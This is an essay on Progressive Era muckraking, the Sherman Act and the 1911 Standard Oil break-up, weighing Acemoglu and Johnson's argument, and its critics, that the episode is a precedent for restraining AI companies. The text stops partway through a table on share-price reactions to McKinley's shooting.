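# Progressive Era muckraking and trust-busting as a precedent for restraining AI firms

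## The muckrakers, the Sherman Act and the break-up of Standard Oil

The Progressive Era was a period of American reform from roughly the 1890s to the First World War. One of its main concerns was the "trust", a word that first meant a legal device for putting rival companies under one set of trustees and soon came to mean any company that dominated its industry. Magazine journalists exposed how the trusts did business, Congress passed laws against monopoly, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke up the best-known trust, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Some writers, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, now cite the episode as a precedent for restraining the leading AI companies. Others doubt that the reforms did much to reduce corporate power, or that the lesson applies to AI.

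### How Standard Oil grew

Rockefeller and his partners incorporated the Standard Oil Company in Ohio in 1870. It refined crude oil, mostly into kerosene for lamps, in a crowded industry where new refineries kept opening and prices kept falling. During the 1870s the company's share of the American petroleum industry grew from about 4 to about 90 percent. In *The Problem of Bigness*, the economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux (2019) attributes this growth more to railroad rebates (secret discounts on freight) than to any early advantage in efficiency.

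The decisive episode came in 1872, when the railroads that served the oil region made a plan to stop undercutting one another. A select group of refiners, the South Improvement Company, would divide the oil traffic among the railroads. In return it would get rebates on its own shipments and "drawbacks", payments on the oil that its competitors shipped. Refiners outside the group would have paid more for freight, and part of the money would have gone to their rivals. Oil producers resisted violently and the railroads never put the plan into effect. But for several months it looked as though they would, and Rockefeller used those months to buy out other Cleveland refiners. The government later alleged that Standard had acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 or 40 refineries by the end of this campaign, according to the summary of the charges in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil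 Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911).

Some historians, including Alfred Chandler, have argued that the rebates simply paid Standard for savings it brought the railroads. There probably were such savings, but it is hard to see how they could justify paying Standard on other companies' oil. Lamoreaux adds that a firm outside a cartel normally does well because it can undersell the members, so the Cleveland refiners who sold out at prices they thought too low must have feared something other than an ordinary cartel. Customers had less to complain about, since the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents over the decade. Critics mainly attacked Standard's treatment of competitors and its influence on politics.

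All this buying created a legal problem, because Ohio, like most states, did not let one corporation own stock in another. Standard's lawyers got around this by creating a trust. Under an agreement of January 1882, which followed an earlier one of 1879, nine trustees took over the stock of forty companies and gave the owners trust certificates that entitled them to a share of the combined profits. The trustees voted all the stock, so they could run the forty companies as one. Whisky, sugar and lead producers soon formed combinations of their own.

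Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued Standard Oil of Ohio, and did not drop the case when the Republican party boss Marcus Hanna wrote to warn him that it would hurt his career. In 1892 the state's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust. The trustees then dissolved the trust, at least on paper. The government later said they had moved the stock of 64 of their 84 companies into the other 20, which the trustees, their families and their associates virtually owned. New Jersey had meanwhile relaxed its law to let one corporation own others. In 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its new shares for the stock of the rest of the group. This made it a holding company, which controls other corporations by owning their shares, and Rockefeller's circle kept a majority of its board.

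Standard Oil's share of refining was already falling before its break-up in 1911. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, put its share of American refining capacity at 90 to 95 percent in 1880, 82 percent in 1899, 70 percent in 1906 and 64 percent in 1911. They attribute the fall largely to new oil fields. Standard mostly stayed out of the Gulf Coast after oil was discovered there, partly because Texas had brought an antitrust action against its affiliate and partly because the crude yielded little kerosene. Gulf Oil and the Texas Company grew there instead. Standard's share of fuel oil sales dropped from about 85 percent in 1899 to 31 percent in 1906–11, though it still sold about three-quarters of the country's kerosene.

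### The Sherman Act and its slow start

Congress had passed the Sherman Act against these practices in July 1890. Senator John Sherman of Ohio originally proposed to strip tariff protection from manufacturers that used it to destroy smaller rivals. His colleagues on the judiciary committee thought that unenforceable and rewrote the bill around the common-law ban on restraints of trade. Only one lawmaker opposed the result. One historian, cited in a Truthdig history of the act, takes this as proof that insiders knew it would be a sham.

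The Sherman Act has two main provisions:

- Section 1 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. It deals with agreements, such as a deal between rivals to fix prices.
- Section 2 makes it a crime to monopolise any part of that trade, to attempt to, or to conspire with others to do so. A single company acting alone can break it.

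Either offence under the Sherman Act carried a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government could also ask a court to stop the violation. Congress did not define "restraint of trade" or "monopolise", so judges had to decide much of what the terms meant.

For a decade the Sherman Act had little effect on the largest firms, partly because Congress could regulate commerce between states but not production within one. In the sugar trust case of 1895, *United States v. E. C. Knight*, the Supreme Court treated a merger of refineries as production. Lamoreaux adds that judges who stretched the Act to cover a corporation risked weakening the states' control of it. States chartered corporations, but under the doctrine of the time a state lost its jurisdiction wherever federal power took over. Agreements between separate companies were easier to challenge, and the government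 won two cases in the late 1890s against railroads that had set rates together.

Businesses meanwhile merged on a scale the country had not seen. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations, about a third of which started out with more than 70 percent of their market. *The Progressives and the Invention of Antitrust I* (Hovenkamp, 2026), drawing on a review of the time, reports that virtually all the economists who spoke at a large conference on trusts in Chicago in 1899 doubted that the Sherman Act would be effective. The speakers gave as much attention to tariff reform, changes in corporation law and doing nothing as to the Act.

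### The magazines and Ida Tarbell

Print was the only mass medium, and it was growing fast. The United States had about 575 magazines in 1860 and more than 5,000 by 1895 (Gorton, 2026, *Ida Tarbell Takes on Rockefeller*). *McClure's Magazine*, founded in 1893, reached some 400,000 subscribers by mixing entertainment with exposés, including Lincoln Steffens's reports on corrupt city governments. Henry Demarest Lloyd had already attacked Standard Oil in his book *Wealth Against Commonwealth* (1894). In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the Chicago meatpacking plants, and David Graham Phillips accused senators of serving corporate interests in "The Treason of the Senate". President Theodore Roosevelt gave such writers their name, "muckrakers", that same year. He meant it as a criticism, taking it from a character obsessed with filth in John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*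 (OpenStax, *The Origins of the Progressive Spirit in America*).

Ida Tarbell, who disliked being called a muckraker, published her history of Standard Oil in *McClure's* in nineteen parts from November 1902 to October 1904. The magazine's editors wanted to explain the trusts by following one in detail. They had considered sugar and meatpacking before a huge oil strike at Spindletop, Texas, in January 1901 helped persuade them to choose oil.

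Standard also suited a historian because it had been under investigation almost continuously since its founding. Tarbell listed her sources in her preface, reprinted in The Observatory's *The History of the Standard Oil Company*. Congress and several state legislatures had questioned Rockefeller and his colleagues under oath, and the published volumes of these investigations contained the company's charters and many of its contracts with railroads. She examined the files of civil suits, often in manuscript, at the courthouses that held them. Independent oil men let her read their private correspondence. She also interviewed scores of people in the oil towns and discussed nearly every important episode with officers of Standard, who had offered to help. Much of her evidence was therefore already public, though scattered through volumes that few people would read.

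Tarbell had a personal stake in the story, having grown up in the Pennsylvania oil region, where her father was one of the independents caught up in the fight of 1872. Gorton writes that the South Improvement scheme bankrupted him. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* says instead that he made wooden barrels and that Tarbell blamed his ruin on Rockefeller's use of railroad tank cars. Tarbell insisted that she never held Standard's size or wealth against it, and she devoted a chapter to its "legitimate greatness". Gorton does not quite believe her, and thinks confirmation bias shaped her final portrait of Rockefeller.

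That criticism seems fair for Tarbell's July 1905 character study of Rockefeller. She had watched him in church to prepare it, and she sneered at his house and called his faith superstition. The criticism weakens her account of the rebates and purchases much less, because that account rests on records that other people could check.

### From Northern Securities to the Supreme Court

The government began acting against trusts before Tarbell's first instalment appeared. On 19 February 1902 Roosevelt's attorney general, Philander Knox, announced a suit against the Northern Securities Company, and he filed it on 10 March. According to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Trust-Busting*, the banker J. P. Morgan and the railroad owner James J. Hill had created this holding company to put the Great Northern, its competitor the Northern Pacific and a third railroad, the Chicago, Burlington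 and Quincy, under one owner. The government won in the Supreme Court in 1904. The ruling mattered a good deal to Standard Oil because it showed that a holding company could violate the Sherman Act.

In 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations, which could investigate companies and publish what it found. The bureau reported that Standard Oil had gone on receiving what amounted to rebates long after Congress outlawed them in 1887. Lamoreaux credits its work with prompting the Hepburn amendment of 1906, which closed the loophole. Prosecutors also charged Standard under the rebate laws. In 1907 federal judge Kenesaw Mountain Landis fined the company a record $29,240,000 on 1,462 counts, but a higher court set the fine aside, according to Time's *The Standard Oil*.

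The larger case began on 15 November 1906, when the government sued the New Jersey company, some seventy other companies and partnerships, and seven men, including Rockefeller, in the federal court in Missouri. It charged them with a single conspiracy that began in 1870 and continued under the trust and then the holding company. The alleged methods included rebates, control of pipelines, price cuts only where a competitor was selling, spying on rivals, and sham "independent" companies that Standard secretly owned. The defendants replied that the companies had always had the same owners and so had never been competitors, and that their success came from skill and lower costs. The evidence filled twenty-three volumes, about 12,000 pages. Four judges found for the government in November 1909, and Standard appealed.

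### The rule of reason

The Supreme Court decided the case on 15 May 1911. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025) calls the decision unanimous, but UPI's wire report from the next day, *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911), says Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. Both are right in a way, since every justice agreed that Standard had broken the law, though Harlan objected to how the majority interpreted it.

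Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits "every" contract in restraint of trade. In the railroad cases of the 1890s, the Supreme Court took the word literally and refused to make an exception for reasonable restraints. Chief Justice Edward White argued in Standard Oil that judges needed a standard for deciding what counts as a restraint of trade, because Congress had not defined the term. He took the standard from the common law, which had long tolerated limited and reasonable restraints. Under this reading, known as the rule of reason, the act forbids only unreasonable or "undue" restraints.

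Under the test, bringing so many companies and so much capital under one owner created a presumption that the owners meant to dominate the industry. The company's conduct could then confirm that presumption, so size alone was not illegal. White thought Standard's record left no real doubt that it had set out to drive others from the field.

Robert Bork and other later scholars read the rule of reason as a test of harm to consumers. Lamoreaux rejects this reading because White never tried to measure consumers' losses and focused on what Standard did to its rivals. White did list higher prices among the main evils the law was meant to prevent, but the finding against Standard rests on its exclusion of rivals.

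Harlan thought the majority had rewritten the statute by adding the word "unreasonable", when Congress had known of the literal reading for some fifteen years and had declined to change it. He also feared that the separated Standard companies would take the opinion as permission to make new agreements with one another, so long as a court might find them reasonable. Two weeks later the Court applied the same rule in *United States of America v. American Tobacco Company* (1911) and found against the tobacco trust too.

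### How the break-up worked

The Court ordered a structural remedy, one that changes what a company owns. White reasoned that an order forbidding future violations would usually be enough, but that here the combination was itself the offence. The decree barred the New Jersey company from voting its shares in 37 subsidiaries or collecting dividends on them. The company could only distribute the shares to its own stockholders. The justices allowed at least six months for the distribution instead of the lower court's thirty days, and they struck out a ban on interstate trade in the meantime because they feared it would cut off the country's oil.

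In the break-up, a shareholder who owned 1 percent of the New Jersey company received 1 percent of Atlantic Refining, because the parent held all of its stock. The parent held nearly all of Standard Oil of Indiana, so the shareholder received almost exactly 1 percent of that company too. The parent owned only about 56 percent of Chesebrough Manufacturing, so the shareholder's stake there was a little over half a percent. The shareholder also kept 1 percent of the New Jersey company, which stayed in business. Rockefeller, the largest stockholder, received shares in every company on the same terms.

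At first, the same people owned all the companies that were now supposed to compete, and the decree did not require anyone to sell their shares. The Court relied on a conduct remedy, an order about behaviour, to keep the companies apart. It forbade the owners and the companies to rebuild the combination by any means, but they could still make ordinary lawful contracts with each other.

### The laws of 1914

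The rule of reason left businesses and prosecutors unsure what a large company could legally do. Standard Oil had been an easy case because it had a near-monopoly and there were decades of evidence about how it got one. Other large firms had grown by innovating and then used rough methods to stay dominant, and Roosevelt's distinction between "good" and "bad" trusts did little to help classify them. Congress responded in 1914 with two laws.

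The Clayton Act banned specific practices where they might substantially lessen competition. These included charging different buyers different prices, making customers promise not to deal with a competitor, and buying a rival company's stock. The first and last look a lot like Standard's local price cuts and its holding company. The Federal Trade Commission Act instead outlawed "unfair methods of competition" without listing them, and it set up a permanent commission that could investigate companies, decide which methods were unfair, and order a company to stop using them.

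## The case for the precedent

Acemoglu and Johnson make the fullest case for learning from the Progressives in chapter 11 of *Power and Progress* (2023), their history of who gained from new technology over the past thousand years. They argue that workers gained when technology made them more productive and they had enough power to claim a share of the proceeds, so better machines do not automatically raise most people's living standards. They think digital technology now meets neither condition, because a few large companies choose its direction and have favoured automation, surveillance and advertising. AI could continue or break that trend. To change course, they propose changing the public narrative, building organisations that can stand up to the companies, and then passing specific policies.

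### From exposure to law

In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, the muckrakers gave middle-class Americans a view of the trusts that they could not get from legislators, tycoons or friendly newspapers, and this changed what people would accept from a company. Their main example is Ida Tarbell, who they stress was not running for office or committed to one cause. For AI, they want the public and its leaders to stop deferring to technology billionaires. People don't need to be AI experts to ask whether a new system will help workers or replace them, and large investors can ask too. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that this will move the tycoons, but they have more hope for managers and for young people entering the industry. They report that managers with business degrees tend to hold down wages, presumably because of the doctrine that a company's only duty is to make profits. A different doctrine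 might change how these managers behave.

Anger at the companies achieves little until people organise. Acemoglu and Johnson call for "countervailing powers", groups such as unions and civic associations that are strong enough to resist large companies. The Progressives built on earlier farmers' movements and added the urban middle classes. Mary Harris "Mother" Jones organised miners and in 1903 led a march of child workers to Theodore Roosevelt's summer home. Politicians in both main parties then won elections on Progressive programmes.

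They do not expect the old unions to return in the same form. Blue-collar production workers were only about 14 percent of the American workforce by 2016, and employees now have less in common with one another. Their model is the Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, where workers organised themselves, raised money on GoFundMe and campaigned about monitoring, short breaks and injuries. They also want more civic groups, because people who want tighter rules on AI will benefit from them whether or not they campaign, and so have a reason to leave the campaigning to others. An organisation can make it easier to take part and more embarrassing not to. "Data unions" would let users bargain collectively over their personal data. A platform can easily replace one user's data with another's, so a single user has no leverage over the price, but a large group might.

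The last step is to turn this pressure into law. Acemoglu and Johnson list the food and meat inspection acts and the antitrust laws of 1914, but they rate some political reforms as more consequential: the 1907 ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates, the federal income tax, the direct election of senators and votes for women. Their precedent is therefore much broader than trust-busting, and a good part of it concerned who could influence the government.

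### The example of renewable energy

Acemoglu and Johnson's other, more recent example is the environmental movement. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) helped change how people thought about the environment and the climate. Greenpeace, the European Green parties and later the climate strikes organised people. Governments responded with carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and limits on emissions. In the mid-2000s solar power cost more than twenty times as much as energy from fossil fuels, and wind about ten times as much. Both later became cheaper. Acemoglu and Johnson credit subsidies more than carbon taxes, which they think are still too low to redirect much investment.

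Acemoglu and Johnson also use the energy example to answer the common worry that Western restraint would achieve nothing if Chinese companies carried on as before. Chinese manufacturers began making solar panels in the late 1990s largely to meet European demand, and their production then lowered costs for everyone. Acemoglu and Johnson expect a Western change of direction in AI to influence Chinese investment in a similar way.

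Renewable energy supports their mechanism better than the Progressive Era does, because public policy changed which technologies companies built, whereas the 1911 decree changed who owned the refineries. But they admit that energy was easier in one respect, because by the 1980s scientists could measure the carbon each fuel emitted, while nobody has an equally good measure of what a digital tool does to jobs. Software that tracks employees, for instance, may create new tasks for managers while eliminating other office work.

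### What they want from antitrust

Acemoglu and Johnson want to break up the largest technology companies, mainly to make innovation more varied. They doubt that a handful of firms with similar business models will try many different uses of AI. They also consider the size of these companies a problem in itself. However, they do not expect a break-up to redirect technology. If Facebook had to give up Instagram and WhatsApp, the three companies would stop sharing data but would still make money by holding users' attention and selling advertisements.

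Most of the change would therefore have to come from other policies. One is a substantial tax on digital advertising, which would make it easier for subscription services to compete. They would also cut or abolish payroll taxes and modestly raise taxes on capital. By their estimate, an American company and its workers together owe about $25,000 in tax on $100,000 of annual wages, while a company that spends $100,000 on equipment to do the same job owes less than $5,000. They would subsidise technologies that make workers more productive, and have the government fund such tools and use them in schools and veterans' hospitals. They reject a tax on automation for now, because officials could not reliably tell which software automates work.

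Acemoglu has repeated most of this since. Markus Academy's (2025) summary of his June 2023 talk records his view that it is not clear we need big technology companies at all. A month after that talk, at a webinar of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, he said that Google and the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership might come to dominate the large models on which other companies build (CEPR, *GEN AI & Market Power*, 2023). He was not very worried about prices, because somewhat more expensive apps "wouldn't be the end of the world". He thought the greater harm would come from the direction these companies chose. He favoured antitrust, including possible break-ups, but called it "a very blunt tool" and not the main one.

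In March 2024 Acemoglu discussed the subject with Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission. According to CEPR's *Reinvigorating Antitrust* (2024), he went further than the book by saying that breaking up Meta, Facebook's parent company, might make matters worse, because the smaller companies could use personal data more aggressively as they fought for market share. He still thought antitrust was worth having because it could disrupt groups of businesses that were pushing technology in the wrong direction.

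Khan agreed that no technology has an inevitable path, but she based her argument on liberty. In her view, Americans wrote antitrust law to stop anyone from gaining too much power over the economy, just as the Constitution does for government. She argued that people who can vote are still not really free if a dominant company pushes them around at work or in business. She had also gone back to the 1914 ban on "unfair methods of competition", because she thought earlier officials had sometimes ignored the word "unfair".

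### What the Progressives achieved, in their account

Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that large companies remained powerful and inequality stayed high after the Progressives' reforms. In chapter 7 they put the income share of the richest 1 percent of American households at about 20 percent in 1913 and more than 22 percent by the end of the 1920s. It fell below 13 percent only by 1960, after the Depression, the New Deal and the Second World War.

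They claim that the Progressives prepared the way for the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. The New Dealers inherited an income tax and a tradition of federal regulation, and they went further. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organise and bargain collectively, and wages then grew about as fast as productivity for a generation after the war. This seems plausible, but their explanation of post-war wages relies heavily on bargaining power, and by their own dates most of that power came twenty years after the Progressive Era. If AI follows this precedent, similar gains would probably take a long time to arrive, and a crisis might come first.

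Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, gave the Progressives more credit. He argued that by 1900 the United States could have gone the way of medieval Venice, where a few families took over trade and then politics and stifled the city's inventiveness. It avoided this partly because political power shifted away from the large corporations during the Progressive Era. He said the shift also made more room for collective bargaining, although *Power and Progress* gives the New Deal the main role there. He also suggested that AI may be a "critical juncture", a period of disruption in which small differences between countries' institutions have large effects. The lecture does not measure the shift in power, so it adds little evidence for the case.

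### Errors in chapter 11

Several details in the chapter do not match the record, and two of them affect the argument.

Standard Oil's share of refining fell from roughly 90 percent in the 1880s to about 64 percent by 1911, when the Supreme Court broke the company up. Acemoglu and Johnson, comparing Standard with Google, Facebook and Amazon, write that it still had 90 percent of the market for oil and oil products in 1911. Their figure makes Standard look like a monopoly that only a court could end, although competition had been reducing its share for years.

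They also write that Tarbell's work inspired the use of the Sherman Act against industrial and railway combinations. This cannot be right for railways. The government announced its suit against Northern Securities nine months before her first article, and it had already won cases against railways in the 1890s. The suit against Standard Oil did come after her series, so a narrower claim could still be true.

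The dates also fit poorly with the three-step plan, since Acemoglu and Johnson write that change can start only with the narrative. Farmers were organising against the railroads in the 1870s, as the law professor Zephyr Teachout (2026) recounts in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*. Congress passed the Sherman Act twelve years before Tarbell began to publish. Acemoglu and Johnson mention the farmers but treat them as background. The sequence looks more like organisation, law, exposure and then enforcement, though exposure may still have been necessary.

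The paper's other errors are minor. It says the "Progressive Party" won 8.5 percent of the vote in 1892, but that was the People's Party, or Populists. It also blames the ruin of Tarbell's father on higher freight charges under a secret 1872 railroad deal, which the railroads never carried out.

Readers cannot easily trace such claims because the book has a long bibliographic essay instead of footnotes. The economics writer Noah Smith complains about this in Noahpinion's *Book review* and lists other doubtful examples, including the authors' praise of Henry Ford as a cooperative employer. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who defends the book in Crooked Timber's *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), concedes the point about Ford.

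### Who would steer the technology

Smith's larger objection is that nobody can know in advance which technologies will help workers. Experts predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists grew. Acemoglu's earlier work found that industrial robots reduced employment, but Smith cites studies of companies in Canada, Spain and Japan in which those that adopted robots hired more people. In Smith's view, a "council of mandarins" choosing among inventions would be guessing. Smith also found no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology for the sake of its workers. This is a serious gap in the precedent, because the Progressives changed how companies competed, what they could sell as food and how they could spend money on elections, but chapter 11 has no example of them choosing between technologies.

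Barthold (2023) makes a similar complaint from a libertarian position in *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*. He writes that Acemoglu and Johnson know past predictions about technology have often failed, yet they never explain why theirs should do better. He recalls the planners who blocked the expansion of nuclear power. A reviewer for the Independent Institute adds that Acemoglu and Johnson ignore regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it was meant to control.

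Acemoglu and Johnson answer the charge of central planning in the book. They say that officials should support broad classes of technology, much as a government can support clean energy without choosing between wind and solar, and should not design algorithms or pick winning companies. They want more variety and do not aim to stop automation, so a rough measure would be enough. They suggest the labour share, which is the part of a company's value added that goes to its workers. Companies whose technology raised it could receive a subsidy.

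I think this answers Smith on subsidies for technologies already in use, because the government could wait to see what happened to the labour share before paying. The scheme would be close to the wage subsidies Smith prefers, which also reward companies for making workers more valuable. It works less well for research, where somebody has to choose what to subsidise before the results are known. To limit capture, Acemoglu and Johnson propose publishing officials' meetings with lobbyists and limiting corporate money in universities. Those rules would need a strong public movement, which they admit is "not just around the corner".

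### Other lessons from the same period

Khan, Teachout and the law professor Tim Wu belong to the neo-Brandeisian school. They follow Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, in arguing that large corporations can endanger democracy as well as raise prices. Wu took the title of his book *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) from Brandeis. Politicians in both parties have also used this history. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, traced monopoly from the Gilded Age to the digital age in *Antitrust* (2021), and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held up Theodore Roosevelt's fight with the trusts as an example in *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021).

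Teachout describes the heads of today's technology companies as new robber barons, and sees local campaigns against data centres as heirs to the Boston Tea Party. She also shows that the reformers disagreed. Brandeis wanted to break up monopolies and spread ownership widely, while the writer Herbert Croly and Theodore Roosevelt accepted giant companies as inevitable and wanted government experts to supervise them. Teachout sides firmly with Brandeis. Her earlier article for The Nation, *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* (2025), presented a proposal from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, for the cloud computing on which AI runs. The three largest providers would first have to offer fair access at regulated rates, and later sell their cloud businesses. Acemoglu and Johnson's proposed break-ups come from Brandeis, but their subsidies and their interest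 in steering technology are closer to Croly.

OpenAI has also appealed to the period. In April 2026 it published a 13-page paper on industrial policy, which Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes as saying that the Progressive Era and the New Deal "helped modernize the social contract" for an industrial world. OpenAI presented the ideas as a way to start a conversation, and by June it had received more than 400 responses, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The proposals include a public wealth fund, a safety net that responds quickly to job losses and faster construction of the electric grid, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). These measures would share the gains from AI or help companies build it, but none would make an AI company smaller. Some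 critics called the paper a cover for avoiding regulation, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026). On the day the paper appeared, *The New Yorker* published a long investigation, similar in genre to Tarbell's work, that questioned the trustworthiness of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, draws his example from the industrialists rather than the reformers. In January 2026 he published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In a passage that the blogger Cyanbane reproduces in *soup of numbers and operations*, Amodei writes that even Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie felt a strong obligation to give back to society. He thinks the people who profit most from AI should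 "give away both their wealth and their power", and he calls reviving that spirit a large part of the solution. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he has also said the sudden concentration of power in his industry makes him uncomfortable.

Acemoglu and Johnson discuss a similar hope in chapter 7. Some employers in the early twentieth century voluntarily offered high wages and pensions, and admirers expected this "welfare capitalism" to spread the gains from new technology. Acemoglu and Johnson found that it depended too much on managers who also wanted higher profits. In their view, it became dependable only when workers had unions and laws to enforce it.

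## Whether the reforms reduced corporate power

Acemoglu and Johnson's precedent holds only if public pressure produced the Progressive laws and those laws limited what large companies could do. Historians have argued about the laws' origins since the 1960s, while economists have mostly used share prices to judge their effects.

### Who wanted the laws

Gabriel Kolko, a socialist historian, argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that big business wanted federal regulation and did much to shape it. According to a summary by the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, Kolko found that companies in steel, oil, insurance, meatpacking and other industries still faced more competition than they wanted, even after the great mergers. Leading businessmen therefore turned to politics to protect their positions, since federal rules could hold back smaller rivals and head off more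 radical demands. If Kolko was right, the muckrakers may have helped companies get regulation they already wanted. Kolko's book made scholars "highly suspicious" of the Progressives, according to Friedman's (2000) review of *Roots of Reform*.

There is good evidence for Kolko's starting point. Lamoreaux cites a 1935 study of 136 large mergers, which found that only 44 percent succeeded and 37 percent failed completely. Some executives also wanted federal supervision. *Hunting the Big Five* (Langlois 2018) describes how Theodore Roosevelt made gentlemen's agreements with companies he considered good, and wanted a federal agency to take over this work from the courts. Many executives liked the idea because they found the Sherman Act unpredictable, and the National Civic Federation began drafting a bill. But Roosevelt took over the drafting and alienated labour, small business and big business,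 and the bill failed.

Other episodes fit Kolko's thesis badly. Standard Oil executives lobbied against the creation of the Bureau of Corporations, and Roosevelt got it through Congress partly by releasing their telegram. Kolko also argued that the railroads got the regulation they wanted in 1887, but Langlois cites later research in which the main winners were customers who shipped goods over short distances.

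Free-market writers admired Kolko for decades because he seemed to show that monopolists needed the government's help. Some have since turned against him, including Bradley and Donway in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*. *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* also criticizes his "surprisingly weak evidence", though its charge that he had doctored a quotation had to be withdrawn. Kolko seems to have been right about what some executives hoped for, but he probably overstated how much of it they got.

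In *Roots of Reform* (1999), Elizabeth Sanders argues from legislative records that organised farmers in the South, Midwest and West were the main force behind most of the laws that increased national control over private economic power. These farmers sought an alliance with urban workers against the industrialists and financiers of the Northeast. Her account fits the early date of the Sherman Act and supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that organisation matters, although they give the urban middle classes a larger role.

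Farmers wanted lower tariffs and a looser currency, and they believed that tariffs encouraged monopoly by keeping out foreign competitors. In Langlois's account, Senator Sherman offered them an antitrust law instead so that his party could keep its tariffs, and enforcing it was never the aim. On this view, Congress responded to real public pressure with a symbolic law that later presidents happened to find useful.

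### What the magazines changed

*Media versus Special Interests* (Dyck, Moss and Zingales, 2008) is the best test of the muckrakers' influence. It argues that most people have little reason to study railroad rates or meat inspection, because one vote almost never decides an election, while companies with money at stake have a strong reason to. A magazine can narrow this gap in knowledge by making the subject entertaining. Dyck and colleagues studied 1902 to 1917 because there was no national radio or television, so people in some districts saw far more muckraking than people in others.

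They collected the final votes in Congress on domestic regulation, 40 in the House and 34 in the Senate, and marked whether muckraking magazines had covered each issue. To measure exposure in the House, they used the town-by-town circulation figures that *McClure's* published in 1917. Circulation averaged about 1,300 copies per congressional district, but it was 90 in one North Dakota district and more than 11,000 in one California district.

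Dyck and colleagues used an existing left-to-right scale of politicians' voting records to score votes without deciding which ones served the public. On each bill, they gave each representative the average position of everyone who voted the same way. For example, if 40 Democrats at −0.19 and 11 of the 60 Republicans at 0.27 vote for a bill, and the other Republicans vote against it, each yes vote scores about −0.09 and each no vote scores 0.27. They then tested whether representatives moved to the left of their own average on issues the magazines had covered, and whether the shift was larger where *McClure's* sold well.

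Muckraking magazines moved representatives' votes to the left, but not by much. Each extra thousand copies in a district was associated with a leftward shift of 0.022 to 0.024 in its representative's voting score on the issues the magazines had covered. Dyck and colleagues call the effect large because representatives of districts with circulation one standard deviation above average voted 79 percent further left. However, that percentage is relative to an average score close to zero, and the shift was only about 8 percent of a standard deviation in scores. The covered issues also include many tariff votes, so the result is not specifically about trusts.

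Dyck and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that people who already cared about an issue may have both bought the magazines and elected representatives who agreed with them. To address this, they looked at how senators voted after "The Treason of the Senate", a 1906 *Cosmopolitan* series that attacked 21 senators by name. Those senators afterwards voted further left on regulation, while senators in general moved to the right. But the change was no greater in states where *Cosmopolitan* sold well, as it should have been if angry readers were the cause.

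The votes on the direct election of senators are more convincing. State legislatures chose senators at the time. The Senate rejected a constitutional amendment to change this in 1902, before the series, and passed essentially the same one in 1911, after it. *Cosmopolitan*'s circulation in a state had no significant relation to how its senators voted in 1902. But where circulation was one standard deviation higher, a Senate seat was 14 percentage points more likely to switch from no to yes by 1911. Among the 20 senators who voted both times, the difference was 31 points.

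If readers' long-standing views explained the pattern, it should have shown up in 1902 too. Opinion in those states could still have changed for other reasons. By 1911 twenty states had adopted their own plans for letting voters choose senators. Dyck and colleagues allowed for these plans in their main estimates, but the plans are a sign of a wider movement. The circulation figures also date from 1915, four years after the second vote. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that exposure helped pass a reform that Acemoglu and Johnson consider more important than the antitrust laws.

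Exposure also seems to have mattered for the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. According to Dyck and colleagues, the economists Marc Law and Gary Libecap (2006) found that business interests explained less of how members of Congress voted after the muckraking articles appeared.

Muckraking faded after about 1912. Charles Edward Russell, who wrote for *Everybody's*, blamed advertisers. He recalled that the magazine lost seven pages of advertisements, for ham, soap, fertiliser and other products, while it ran his series on the beef trust. Other writers thought that readers had either grown tired of scandals or come to believe that the government was now doing the investigating. *Advertiser pressure and control of the news* compares how muckraking magazines and other magazines fared, and generally finds no evidence of an advertising boycott. That makes a loss of public interest the more likely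 explanation, and suggests that exposure can help to pass a law but may not last long enough to ensure that officials enforce it.

### What investors expected from Roosevelt

The government brought three antitrust cases under President William McKinley, against defendants such as coal dealers in California, and 43 under Roosevelt. The presidency changed hands suddenly after an anarchist shot McKinley on 6 September 1901. *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2018) uses this sudden change for an event study, which infers what investors expect from how share prices move after news.

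McKinley did not die at once, so investors had to change their minds several times in ten days. Baker and colleagues compared recently merged companies, which had the most to fear from antitrust suits, with other companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

| Trading day in September 1901 | News | Average change in share prices | Merged companies compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | McKinley shot the afternoon before | −6.2% | −1.75 points |
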